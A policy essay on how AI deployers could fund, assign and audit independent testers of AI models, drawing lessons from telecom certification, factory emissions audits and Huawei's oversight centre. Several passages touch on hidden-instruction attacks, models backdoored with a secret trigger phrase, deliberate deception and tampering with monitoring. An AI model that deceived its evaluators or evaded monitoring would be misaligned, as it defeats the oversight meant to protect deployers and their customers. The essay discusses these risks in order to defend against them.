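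A body that Huawei owned and paid for helped to produce three damaging public reports in a row, most likely because Huawei could not respond by hiring someone else. The British government treated the centre as a condition of Huawei's role in the country's networks, so closing or underfunding it would have put that business at risk. Officials led the board that wrote the conclusions, and they wanted accurate ones because they were responsible for national security. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* records that the accountants Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern.

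This is only one case, but it suggests that the power to choose and dismiss a tester can matter more than who funds the tester. It also shows that even a candid tester can be slow to find problems. Huawei's software engineering was probably no better in 2016, when the board was satisfied, than in 2018. By then the centre had been open for eight years, with Huawei's source code and only one company to study, whereas AI testers usually have a few weeks.

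### An experiment with factory auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it and left the rest under the old one.

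The new system assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid them a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The technicians took readings at factories under the old system too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

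Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The technicians' readings put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

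The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, and the dirtiest factories made the largest reductions. The effect was moderate, but the researchers had not changed the pollution limits or the penalties. The factories apparently cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment.

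The experiment is the best available evidence on how to organise testers, but the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, so the effect of each is unknown. A consortium that copied only the cheapest part might get little benefit. The factories in Gujarat also had to let the auditor in, whereas an AI developer has no such duty towards a consortium and could turn away an assigned tester it disliked.

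Repeat tests are also harder to interpret for AI models than for chimneys. Competent technicians get roughly the same reading from a chimney, but an AI model can fail a different number of trials each time it is tested. Suppose one tester reports two failures in 1,000 trials and a second, using the same model and method, finds five. If the trials are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time, so the consortium should not penalise either tester. If the second tester finds 12 failures, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 comparisons, and the consortium should examine how the first tester scored its trials.

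### Four levels of assurance for AI

Developers usually choose their outside assessors and negotiate each contract privately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing this arrangement with audits of whole companies and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the model is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a model is dangerous.

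| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly by sending the model questions through the developer's interface | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and the option to remove all safeguards | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
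| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues describe these costs as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

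A deployer consortium could learn a good deal at AAL-1. Testers don't need the developer's internal emails to find out whether an agent opens the wrong client's folder. But auditors at that level mostly accept the developer's statements without checking them, including its assurance that customers will get the model that was tested. At AAL-2, auditors would check this by comparing statistical signatures of the tested model and the one on sale. HCSEC's trouble with Huawei's software suggests this check is worth paying for.

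The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits how much an auditor can rely on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they own.

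Eight organisations, including the research institute RAND and the non-profit evaluators METR and Transluce, set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum has already produced a first standard for independent AI evaluation, called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and forbids payment that depends on the result. The forum also wants evaluators and developers to use the standard when they draft contracts, so that they don't negotiate access and publication from scratch each time.

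Banning payment by result is necessary but does not go far enough. Auditors in Gujarat did not need a contract that paid extra for clean readings, because they knew which readings would win them next year's work. Disclosure is not enough either, because it warns readers about a conflict without removing it. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and several of Brundage's co-authors on these proposals work for evaluators that would gain business if audits became normal. They know the practical problems better than most people, but a consortium should not let evaluators define independence on their own.

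### Too few experts without ties

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many other experts work or have worked for AI developers, and often hold shares they cannot easily sell because the company is private.

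Rules from other industries would be hard to apply to such a small field. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. A tester that worked only for the five or so leading developers could not meet either limit. It would need other income, and a consortium could provide some of it.

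Testers also depend on developers for access. A tester that embarrasses a developer may wait longer for the developer's next model, or never get it, even if the consortium pays for the testing. So the consortium also needs developers to agree to access in advance.

The shortage is less severe for some tests than for others. Checking whether an agent respects a list of permissions takes careful engineering, and software testers and security firms could learn to do it within months. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen takes specialists, who are scarce and often need government clearance. Tests for deliberate deception may require people who know how developers train their models, and most of them have worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring recent employees as subcontractors for narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor without such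 ties. This seems a sensible compromise if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it.

Accreditation can help new testers prove their competence, but accreditors need a settled method to check against. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* provides one for tests that a computer scores. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents, which matter greatly to deployers. A consortium could start by accrediting testers for automated tests and approving them case by case for other tests.

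The consortium could also use the developers' staff and equipment. The IECEE, an international certification system for electrical products, allows testing in a customer's own facility after outsiders have checked that the facility is competent. The outsiders then witness and supervise the work, and can adjust their supervision as they gain confidence in the facility. For AI, a developer's engineers could run the trials on the developer's computers while an outside tester chose the trials and watched. The developer would not have to hand over its model, and the consortium would need fewer experts. But the engineers would see the questions, so this arrangement suits published trials better than secret ones.

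### Who else could pay

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 businesspeople responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, the first of the organisations now known as TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) presents this as a precedent for AI. It suits deployers particularly well, because the founders used boilers rather than making them. They also had a strong interest in honest inspections, since a faulty boiler could destroy the owner's building.

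Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay for assessments through a common fund. Each developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so its contribution would grow automatically as it invested more. They estimate that a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

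They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by bringing the founding members together and providing the first money. This would be quick, because the Forum already exists and its members can afford it. But developers would then help shape the fund's rules before the independent managers took over. A voluntary contributor could also threaten to leave after a bad result, a threat Huawei could not make without risking its British business.

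The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a US federal body instead. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. This is close to the Gujarat system, with the added benefit of public oversight of the auditors. But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that expected an embarrassing audit could stay out unless its customers or a law gave it a reason to join. A deployer consortium could give it one by asking for audits and accepting only those from the clearinghouse.

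Insurers could also pay the testers, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and business users of AI in high-stakes sectors as alternative payers, but do not recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Neutral funding does not guarantee useful tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Even an honest auditor can give a developer a certificate to show its customers after testing something trivial. The consortium therefore has to decide what to test before testers receive any money.

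### A fee and assignment rule for deployers

A consortium could combine Gujarat's pool with the fixed relationship that protected HCSEC. Members would pay a levy in proportion to what they spend on AI models, and commit to it for three years so that no member could withdraw over one result. A separate trust would hold the money. Its trustees would not work for developers or members, and they would publish a fixed fee for each kind of job.

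The following hypothetical budget uses the price estimates from Brundage and colleagues. It assumes that five developers each undergo one broad assessment and two tests of new models a year.

| Item | Number per year | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments at AAL-2 | 5 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Tests of new models at AAL-1 | 10 | $450,000 | $4.5 million |
| Rechecks by a second tester | 3 | about $630,000 | $1.9 million |
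| Accreditation and administration | – | – | $0.6 million |
| Total | – | – | $12 million |

If members spent $3 billion a year on models, a levy of 0.4% would cover this budget. A bank that spent $20 million would pay $80,000, which is probably less than the bank would spend to test one model properly on its own. The budget does not cover the millions of trials needed to rule out very rare failures. Those trials could add about $3 million per requirement.

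Developers could contribute too, provided the money gave them no influence. A flat, non-refundable fee paid before testing would be acceptable. A developer that paid by the test and could leave at any time would have much the same power as a factory owner in Gujarat's old system.

For each job, the trust would draw a tester by lottery from the accredited organisations. It would first exclude any organisation that had worked for the developer in the past two years, got more than 15% of its income from the developer, or proposed a lead tester who owned shares in the developer. No organisation could test the same developer more than twice in a row. These exclusions could shrink the pool. If six of ten accredited organisations had ties to the developer, four would remain, and one or two of those might be busy. The consortium might have to relax the two-year rule at first, and should publish every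 exception.

Before any lottery, each developer would sign an agreement to admit whichever tester was drawn. The developer could object only over a conflict of interest or a specific security risk, and an outside arbitrator would decide within days. If the developer still refused, the consortium would list the model as untested. This arrangement is much weaker than the legal duty on factories in Gujarat, and it would work only if enough members cared about the listing when they chose a model.

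The trust would pick one job in five at random for a recheck. The right share depends on what a dishonest tester stands to gain:

Chance of a recheck × chance it exposes a false pass × cost of being caught > gain from a false pass

Banning testers from doing other work for the developers they test is a cheap way to reduce the number of rechecks needed to deter false passes. Suppose a false pass could earn a tester consulting work worth $500,000 in profit, losing its accreditation would cost it $2 million, and a recheck would expose a false pass 80% of the time. The trust would have to recheck more than 31% of jobs to make false passes unprofitable. If the ban cut the possible gain to $100,000, rechecking just over 6% would be enough, so rechecking one job in five would leave a comfortable margin.

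Rechecks would be less useful for attacks on safeguards. If a second team breaks through where the first one failed, it may simply have been more skilful or luckier. The trust should not cut the first team's pay for this, but it could give fewer of these jobs to teams that repeatedly miss serious weaknesses.

The tester would send its report to the developer and the trust at the same time. The developer would have a week to point out factual errors, and the tester would decide whether to correct them. Unlike a manufacturer under the 2022 NESAS rules, the developer would not sign the report or decide who could read it. All members would get the full text, apart from details that could help an attacker, and the public would get a summary for every model, including those that failed. Companies outside the consortium could use the summaries without paying the levy, but a consortium has to accept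 some free-riding if it wants outsiders to trust its results.

The trust could let people outside the consortium, such as academic researchers or patient groups, request a recheck, and it could publish any disagreement between the two testers. These steps could partly offset the members' interest in easy passes.

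## The deployer's own tests before a product goes live

An operator could refuse a phone even after honest testers had certified it. The certificate covered what networks had in common, but each operator ran its own mix of radio frequencies, equipment, SIM cards and services. European law limited operators' right to disconnect phones, but they could still choose which ones to sell. Vodafone's *Interface Specification Mobile* (2025) still warns customers in Germany that devices breaking its rules or disturbing the network "can and will be excluded".

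### Three rounds of testing

Laboratory conformance tests come first. Nielsen (2023), in *GCF certification simplifies technology evolution for mobile network operators and service providers*, counts more than 8,400 test cases in the Global Certification Forum (GCF) database. A phone undergoes only the tests that match its features and frequency bands. Even so, no single operator could test every combination of device, software and network.

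Next, engineers try the phone on live networks, where signals and traffic change constantly, whereas a simulator keeps conditions fixed. Hajo Schulze, who has long represented operators on GCF's board, calls live networks "dirty environments". GCF made these field trials compulsory for 4G devices in 2010. Engineers follow GSMA's *TS.11 V53.0 Device Field and Lab Test Guidelines* (2026), which draw on operators' experience. When they can't easily create a situation on a live network, they use a laboratory copy of the network.

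Manufacturers run the field trials, usually without direct help from the operator. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, says they should try as many network configurations as possible and use another maker's certified phone at the other end of test calls. Colin Hamling told the Global Certification Forum that engineers travelled widely to find networks with the features they needed to test, and that phones often needed exemptions until networks supported those features. A certified phone could therefore have features that nobody had tried on a live network.

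Operator acceptance comes last, on the operator's own network.

### How Verizon came to share its tests

North American operators set up PTCRB in 1997, before GCF existed, as a shared certificate for phones built to second-generation standards. CTIA Certification, which belongs to the American wireless industry's trade association, now runs it. In PTCRB's *Program Management Document* (2025), certification means that a device meets the "minimum requirements for registration" on participating operators' networks. The manufacturer chooses an authorised laboratory, but CTIA Certification reviews the results before it issues a certificate. GCF relies instead on the manufacturer's declaration.

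Operators that are full members of PTCRB require its certificate for every device, but PTCRB tells manufacturers only that the certificate "may accelerate" an operator's own approval. PTCRB's *Get Certified* advises manufacturers to find out whether operators in their target markets want further tests. The scheme also helps small operators that cannot afford a laboratory.

The largest American operators used their control over devices for more than ensuring quality. Most had historically blocked devices that they did not distribute, Lev-Ram (2008) reported in *AT&T and Verizon in race to open up*. The law professor Tim Wu criticised these policies in *Wireless Net Neutrality*, arguing that customers should be able to attach any safe device to a wireless network, as they already could to a wired telephone line. An AI deployer that sells its own model could likewise use "local tests" to keep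 out a rival's. A consortium could discourage this by asking members to publish their reasons for rejecting a certified model.

In November 2007, Verizon announced that it would admit to its network any device that met a minimum technical standard, after testing in its $20 million laboratory. It aimed to process each device in about four weeks, including two to three weeks of testing, according to BetaNews' *Verizon Wireless releases 'open specifications' for device builders*. Verizon still ran its own tests on devices that other operators or certification bodies had already tested.

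Sharing became more attractive as Verizon moved from CDMA, which was much less common outside the United States, to LTE, the global 4G standard. GCF extended its certificate to LTE in December 2010, including a frequency band that American operators were starting to use, according to 3GPP's *GCF Certification for LTE Devices* (2010). Verizon joined GCF in 2011. GCF calls it the first US operator to do so, although three others attended the founding meeting in 1999.

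Chris Schmidt, who helped Verizon make the decision and later joined GCF's board, says certification costs fell significantly, but GCF gives no figure. Verizon also began certifying chipsets in 2011 (Converge Digest, *Verizon Wireless Launches New Certification for 3G/4G Chipsets*, 2011). Many AI deployers buy the same few models, so they already share much of their technology.

### What operators still check

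According to T-Mobile's *Let's get your IoT device ready for our network*, the company's basic test for cameras, vehicles and other connected devices it does not sell now covers only whether the device works with the SIM and the radio network. T-Mobile does not check the device's applications, user experience or security. UScellular, a smaller American operator, had manufacturers run part of its test plan and completed the rest in its own laboratory. It did not use this procedure for phones or any device involved in emergency calls.

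| Test | Time | Charge to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's own tests, 2008 | About four weeks | Market rates |
| PTCRB certificate for a new device, 2025 | Depends on the device | $12,500, plus laboratory fees |
| T-Mobile check of a connected device | From five business days | Free with an approved radio module |
| UScellular check of a connected device | From 35 days | Free |

The shorter times are best cases for simple products. Phones that an operator sells under its own name probably need more work.

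### One thousand test campaigns or twenty

Suppose 50 operators each want to sell the same 20 devices. If every operator tests every device, they run 1,000 test campaigns. At four weeks each, as at Verizon, these would take 4,000 laboratory weeks. With a shared certificate, laboratories would run 20 full campaigns in 80 weeks, and operators would add 1,000 short local checks. If each local check took one week, the total would be 1,080 weeks, a saving of 73%. In general:

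Share saved = 1 − (1 / number of operators) − (length of local check / length of full campaign)

Once a few dozen operators have joined, the saving depends much more on the length of the local check than on the number of members. Another 50 operators would raise the saving only from 73% to 74%, but halving the local check would raise it to about 86%. Nielsen, who runs GCF, says certification cuts operators' internal testing costs by up to 80%. That would be possible if local checks took about a fifth as long as full campaigns, but GCF has an interest in a high figure, and "up to" describes the best case.

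Shared testing would save AI deployers less than it might appear to. If 200 deployers each commissioned basic outside assessments of ten models, at $450,000 per model, they would spend $900 million in total. But most would instead run a few quick trials or trust the developer, so a shared test would mainly give them evidence they would otherwise lack.

### When everyone relies on the same test

The 1,000 campaigns would be wasteful, but they would give 50 operators a chance to notice each fault. If each operator has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. A shared test with a 60% chance of finding the same fault is far better than any one operator's test, but it would miss the fault 40% of the time, and all 50 operators might then sell the phone.

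Real tests overlap, so the advantage of separate testing is smaller than this. In October 2025, the Australian operator Telstra listed 71 older Samsung models that could fail to reach the emergency number, Triple Zero. The fault appeared when the Telstra and Optus networks were both unavailable and the phone had to use Vodafone's. According to iTnews' *Telstra finds firmware locked Samsung handsets to Vodafone for Triple-0 calls*, the phones looked only for Vodafone's 3G network, which had closed.

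All three operators said they regularly tested phones, but Vodafone Australia's *Triple Zero and Samsung Devices* (2025) says this limitation "was not previously known" to Vodafone's owner, TPG Telecom. Telstra discovered the problem only after a Vodafone customer reported that a Samsung phone could not make emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Samsung triple zero firmware issue set to grow as inquiry nears*. In November, TPG reported the death of a customer who relied on an affected phone. iTnews' *Samsung hits back, warns against old tech for triple zero* links the circumstances of the death to emergency calling.

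It is unclear whether GCF had certified these phones, so the case doesn't prove that its tests had a gap. It suggests that the three operators' tests were far from independent. An operator that tests mainly on its own network can easily miss what happens when a phone has to use a competitor's. A phone could also have passed a test of this exact situation while the 3G network was still open.

Official approval can leave a similar gap. Telecompaper's *Phones sold in Iceland to undergo 112 support testing* reports that some phones in Iceland met European rules but could not call 112 after operators closed their 2G and 3G networks. Iceland's regulator has proposed that importers and retailers test phones before selling them. Australia is spending $12 million over three years on a testing facility at the University of Technology Sydney, according to iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of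 triple zero legislation*. In October 2026, AT&T warned that some new iPhone 18 Pro Max phones might not be able to call 911, according to International Business Times' *AT&T Warns iPhone 18 Pro Max Users Some Phones Can't Call 911* (2026).

An AI consortium could keep some of the variety of separate testing by having each member spend a day or two on trials outside the shared test and send the results to the others. If each of 50 members had just a 2% chance of finding a fault that the shared test missed, at least one would find it about 64% of the time. With a shared test that catches 60% of faults, the combination would catch about 85%. Members would have to choose their trials separately, because 50 companies copying the same questions would add little.

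### What depends on the model and what depends on the deployer

PTCRB already divides tests in a way that AI deployers could adapt. A manufacturer can build a device around a certified module, which contains the radio and its software. According to PTCRB, the device usually needs tests only where it connects to the module, such as at the SIM, power supply and antenna. The certification fee also falls, from $12,500 for an entirely new device to $1,500 for a notebook or tablet with a certified module.

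A single shared test can work for some properties of an AI model. For example, whether a model knows enough chemistry to help someone make a nerve agent depends mainly on its training. But the deployer has to run its own test of whether an agent reveals one customer's address to another, because the result depends heavily on the databases the agent can search and on how the deployer checks customers' identities.

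The division is less clear for AI than for radios, because a deployer's instructions can change almost anything a model does. Further training can change its behavior even more. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that training a model on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. A deployer that retrains a certified model should therefore repeat the shared safety tests.

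A hospital algorithm shows how much results can differ between sites. Epic, a large supplier of patient records systems, sold American hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

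*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At the alert threshold studied, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it would have raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

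The researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the site was not the only cause of the difference. Epic objected that they had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, but the need for tuning is a good argument for local testing. Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, later found values from 0.55 to 0.73 at nine hospitals in a single network, so a hospital could not safely rely even on a result from another hospital in its network. Today's language models are much more complex than Epic's model and may adapt better to a new site, but they also depend on what local records contain.

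### What each side can see

Deployers are well placed to run local tests because they see what happens after an AI system acts. A bank knows when a customer complains, when its staff reverse a refund and how much a mistake costs. The contract may let the developer read the conversation, but the developer often won't learn that the refund was wrong.

The deployer usually can't inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it knows little about how the developer trained the model. It can't see the developer's unreleased models either. If someone trained a model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, a bank testing how the model handles refunds would be very unlikely to find the phrase. Testers with access to the developer's systems and training records would have a better chance, although they could miss it too.

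Deployers also can't see each other's incidents. A trick that makes one bank's agent reveal account details may work at ten others, and the first bank may prefer not to disclose it. The developer can sometimes notice the same attack on several customers. Consortium members could share short descriptions of such attacks, without naming customers, and add them to the shared test.

### Testing a bank's customer-service agent

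Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer customers' questions, look up their accounts and refund fees of up to $50. The agent must pass everything else to an employee. The bank and the consortium could divide the tests like this:

| Property | Shared test of the model | Bank's own test of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within permissions | Invented customers and a standard set of tools | The bank's real software, with dummy accounts |
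| Resisting hidden instructions | Common attacks in emails and documents | Attacks through the bank's own forms and chat window |
| Accurate answers | Reading and arithmetic | The bank's fees, products and legal duties |
| Equal treatment | Same request under different names and in different dialects | Refunds and complaints among the bank's customers |
| Passing a case to a person | Whether the model stops when its instructions require it | Whether an employee answers, and how quickly |
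| Help with weapons, or deliberate deception | Specialist tests with the developer's cooperation | No full test, but the bank reports anything suspicious |

The bank should first check how closely the shared test matches its planned use. Phone manufacturers have to give PTCRB a document listing the features a device supports, so that laboratories know which tests apply. An AI certificate could similarly list the model version, settings, languages and types of tools that testers used. If the testers let the agent read accounts but not make refunds, the bank could not use the certificate to judge how the agent handles refunds.

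It also has to test the model and its own software together, because some faults appear only in combination. For example, its account search might return the records of everyone at the same address. An employee would know not to read them all out, but the agent might give one spouse the other's balance. This could happen even if the model had passed every shared permission test and the search tool had worked for years without causing problems.

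The bank could then run its own version of a field trial. For two weeks, the agent would draft a reply to every real enquiry, but employees would write the replies that customers received. At 10,000 enquiries a day, this would produce 140,000 drafts. Employees could check a random sample of 3,000 in about 150 hours, at three minutes each. If they found no serious errors, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all the drafts had one.

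That could still mean ten serious errors a day. The bank might accept ten wrong refunds, because the $50 cap would limit the loss to $500, but not ten disclosures of private account details. It would need a larger sample to test for privacy errors, or software that prevents the agent from opening other customers' accounts. The bank should set its error limits before the trial, and the employees who judge the results should not work for the team that wants to launch the agent.

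Drafts are limited as evidence because customers never respond to them. The agent might give a good first answer and then make an unauthorised refund after the customer has argued for ten minutes. Employees could act out some longer conversations using dummy accounts, with tactics taken from real complaints and fraud attempts. A small bank may have too few of either to learn from, so it would benefit most from cases that larger consortium members share.

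## Provisional approval, updates and withdrawal

GSM's operators could not easily delay their launch until testing was finished, because they had promised to open their networks in 1991 and the European Community had set the date as 1 July. Only two operators were ready by then, according to Ericsson's *Run-up to the GSM premiere*. The phone tests were ready even later, because laboratories needed a simulator that could run the full approval specification. Britain told its trading partners in GATT's *Notification TBT/Notif.92.167* (1992) that nobody could supply one in time. In April 1992, nine months after the launch date, the operators' group and a European approvals committee adopted a shorter specification.

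### Selling phones before the full tests

The shorter tests led to a temporary permission, which CEPT called interim type approval. A manufacturer applied to a national authority for interim and full approval at the same time. A laboratory then tested the phone's speech functions on an interim simulator. Nobody checked any other functions the phone had, and nobody had to try it on a live network. CEPT wanted every country with a GSM network to accept the approval, and a trial on one country's network would probably have shown little about the others.

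The manufacturer declared that it had designed the phone to meet the full specification, and showed that its factory would keep making phones like the approved sample. It also promised in writing to retrofit or replace every phone sold under interim approval if the model later failed the full tests. Each sale therefore added to the cost of a failure, which gave a manufacturer that doubted its phone a good reason to sell slowly.

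Interim approval could last until 1 January 1994 at the latest. Until then, the manufacturer had to report any changes or added features, and the authority decided whether to test again. If a phone showed "significant errors", the authority could withdraw approval immediately.

It is hard to tell how well this worked. On 10 November 1992, Nokia launched the 1011, which The Register's *15 years ago* (2007) calls the first commercially available GSM phone. Nine days later, Ericsson announced in a press release, reproduced by the IT History Society, that German authorities had given its GH172 an interim certificate. There seems to be no published count of interim approvals, and no account of a manufacturer replacing phones because they later failed. There may be no such account because the phones were good, or because failures went unrecorded.

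Buyers were not inclined to be strict. Ericsson's *God send mobiles* reports that the company delivered its first handheld GSM phones three weeks late and the customer did not invoke the penalty clause. By July 1992 Britain was also planning an interim specification for phones on a related standard, so that its newer networks could compete with GSM. An AI consortium should expect requests for similar exceptions once it has made one for a product that customers are waiting for.

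### 110 days' notice

The Global Certification Forum (GCF) had a different timing problem. Its members kept adding and revising tests, and a manufacturer could hardly certify a phone if the requirements changed halfway through. Claus Andre Madsen, then at Nokia, told the GCF that manufacturers wanted six months to prepare for a new requirement, while operators wanted two weeks. They settled on 110 days at a meeting Nokia hosted in Helsinki.

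AI developers release models too quickly for a 110-day notice period to work well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were out by 9 November 2026, when *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) compared their prices with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. If a consortium had adopted a new test on 9 November with 110 days' notice, the test would have become compulsory on 27 February 2027, 102 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

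Suppose five developers each release a model every four months, at evenly spaced times. A new model then appears about every 24 days, so four or five come out during the notice period, and all can be certified under the old rules. A model released just before the period ends stays in use for another four months. About 230 days after adopting the new test, members could therefore still be buying a model that was never evaluated with it.

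A consortium could instead run each new test on every certified model at once and publish the results, but wait 30 days before letting them affect certificates. If attackers were already exploiting a fault, the result could count immediately. Thirty days is arguably too short to retrain a model, so the consortium could accept a temporary fix, such as a filter or a restriction on a tool, which developers can often add sooner.

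Waiting for full tests would also be expensive for members. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If a bank spends $20 million a year on models and could save two-thirds of that by switching, a 110-day delay would cost it about $4 million. The bank might not get the same results on its own work, but many members would still start using the model before the full tests were finished. A provisional certificate would at least put some conditions on that use.

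### When a model becomes a new product

CEPT did not try to define a new phone. The manufacturer reported every change, and the authority judged whether it mattered. This would be slow for AI services, because they have more parts and both developers and deployers can change them. A consortium could agree most of the answers in advance:

| Change | Who usually makes it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
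| New model, or further training of the old one | Developer | Everything |
| Compressed or faster version of the same model | Developer | A random sample from every shared test |
| New filter or standing instructions | Developer | Refusals, permissions and resistance to hidden instructions |
| New tool, such as one that makes payments | Deployer | Permissions, using that tool |
| New instructions for one business task | Deployer | The deployer's own tests |
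| New price | Developer | Nothing |

Filters and standing instructions would probably cause the most disputes. A developer may change them often, and changing a few words of the instructions can alter a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks. A basic outside assessment costs $450,000, so the consortium could not repeat everything each time. It could instead run a fixed set of difficult trials after each change and order a full retest only if failures rose by more than chance would explain.

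Each update should be compared with the version that originally passed. If ten updates in a row each raised the failure rate by 10%, no single increase would stand out against the previous version, but together they would make the failure rate 2.6 times as high as when the model was certified.

### Phones taken from French shops

Retesting after reported changes misses products that were faulty from the start or were changed without being reported. To catch these, an authority has to test the products customers actually get. This is called market surveillance, and France's radio agency, ANFR, has done it with phones for more than a decade.

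ANFR's *Dossier de presse DAS* (2017) explains that no authority checks a phone before it goes on sale. Instead, ANFR's inspectors take phones from shops without warning, and accredited laboratories measure the specific absorption rate (SAR), the rate at which the body absorbs a phone's radio energy, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). During the test, the phone transmits at full power for six minutes near a liquid-filled dummy. The limit is 2 W/kg for the head and trunk and 4 W/kg for the limbs.

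For the trunk test, the rules used to let the manufacturer choose how far the phone was from the dummy, up to 25 mm. Most chose 15 mm. Between 2012 and 2016 ANFR also measured phones much closer to the dummy, with these results from ANSES's *Possible health effects associated with high specific absorption rate values* (2019), an opinion by the French health and safety agency:

| Distance from the dummy | Phones tested | Phones above 2 W/kg | Highest value |
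|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the manufacturer | 280 | 0 | Within the limit |
| 5 mm | 137 | 18 (13%) | 3.65 W/kg |
| Touching | 272 | 206 (76%) | 7.42 W/kg |

The 206 phones were still legal, because only the measurement at the manufacturer's distance counted. They were not necessarily harmful either, since the limits include a safety factor of 50 and almost all the research on higher exposures used animals or cells. But people were carrying thin phones in their pockets, less than 15 mm from their bodies.

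France took the results to the European Commission, and the maximum distance fell to 5 mm for phones with approval files dated after 25 April 2016. In 2017 ANFR found that seven of 69 phones exceeded the trunk limit, after finding none in the previous five years. Manufacturers recalled two of them and updated the software on the other five.

ANFR's contact measurements exposed a weakness in the test that every phone had passed. An AI developer can also choose favorable test conditions, for example by testing short conversations when customers keep an agent running all day. A consortium should let its surveillance team test models as members use them, even if the rules do not yet allow a model to fail on that basis.

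Some devices still fail after years of checks. ANFR's *Résultats 2024 des contrôles de surveillance du marché des terminaux mobiles* (2025) covers 86 devices, 12 of which needed correction. Manufacturers fixed seven with software and withdrew and recalled five. In 2025 nine of 80 devices exceeded a limit, and eight more models had faults such as missing markings or documents, according to CAICT's *France* (2026). ANFR deliberately includes lesser-known brands, and its 2024 figures include some older cases, so these results don't give failure rates for the whole market. Still, they suggest that a manufacturer's own declaration is not enough, even for a property that laboratories have measured for decades.

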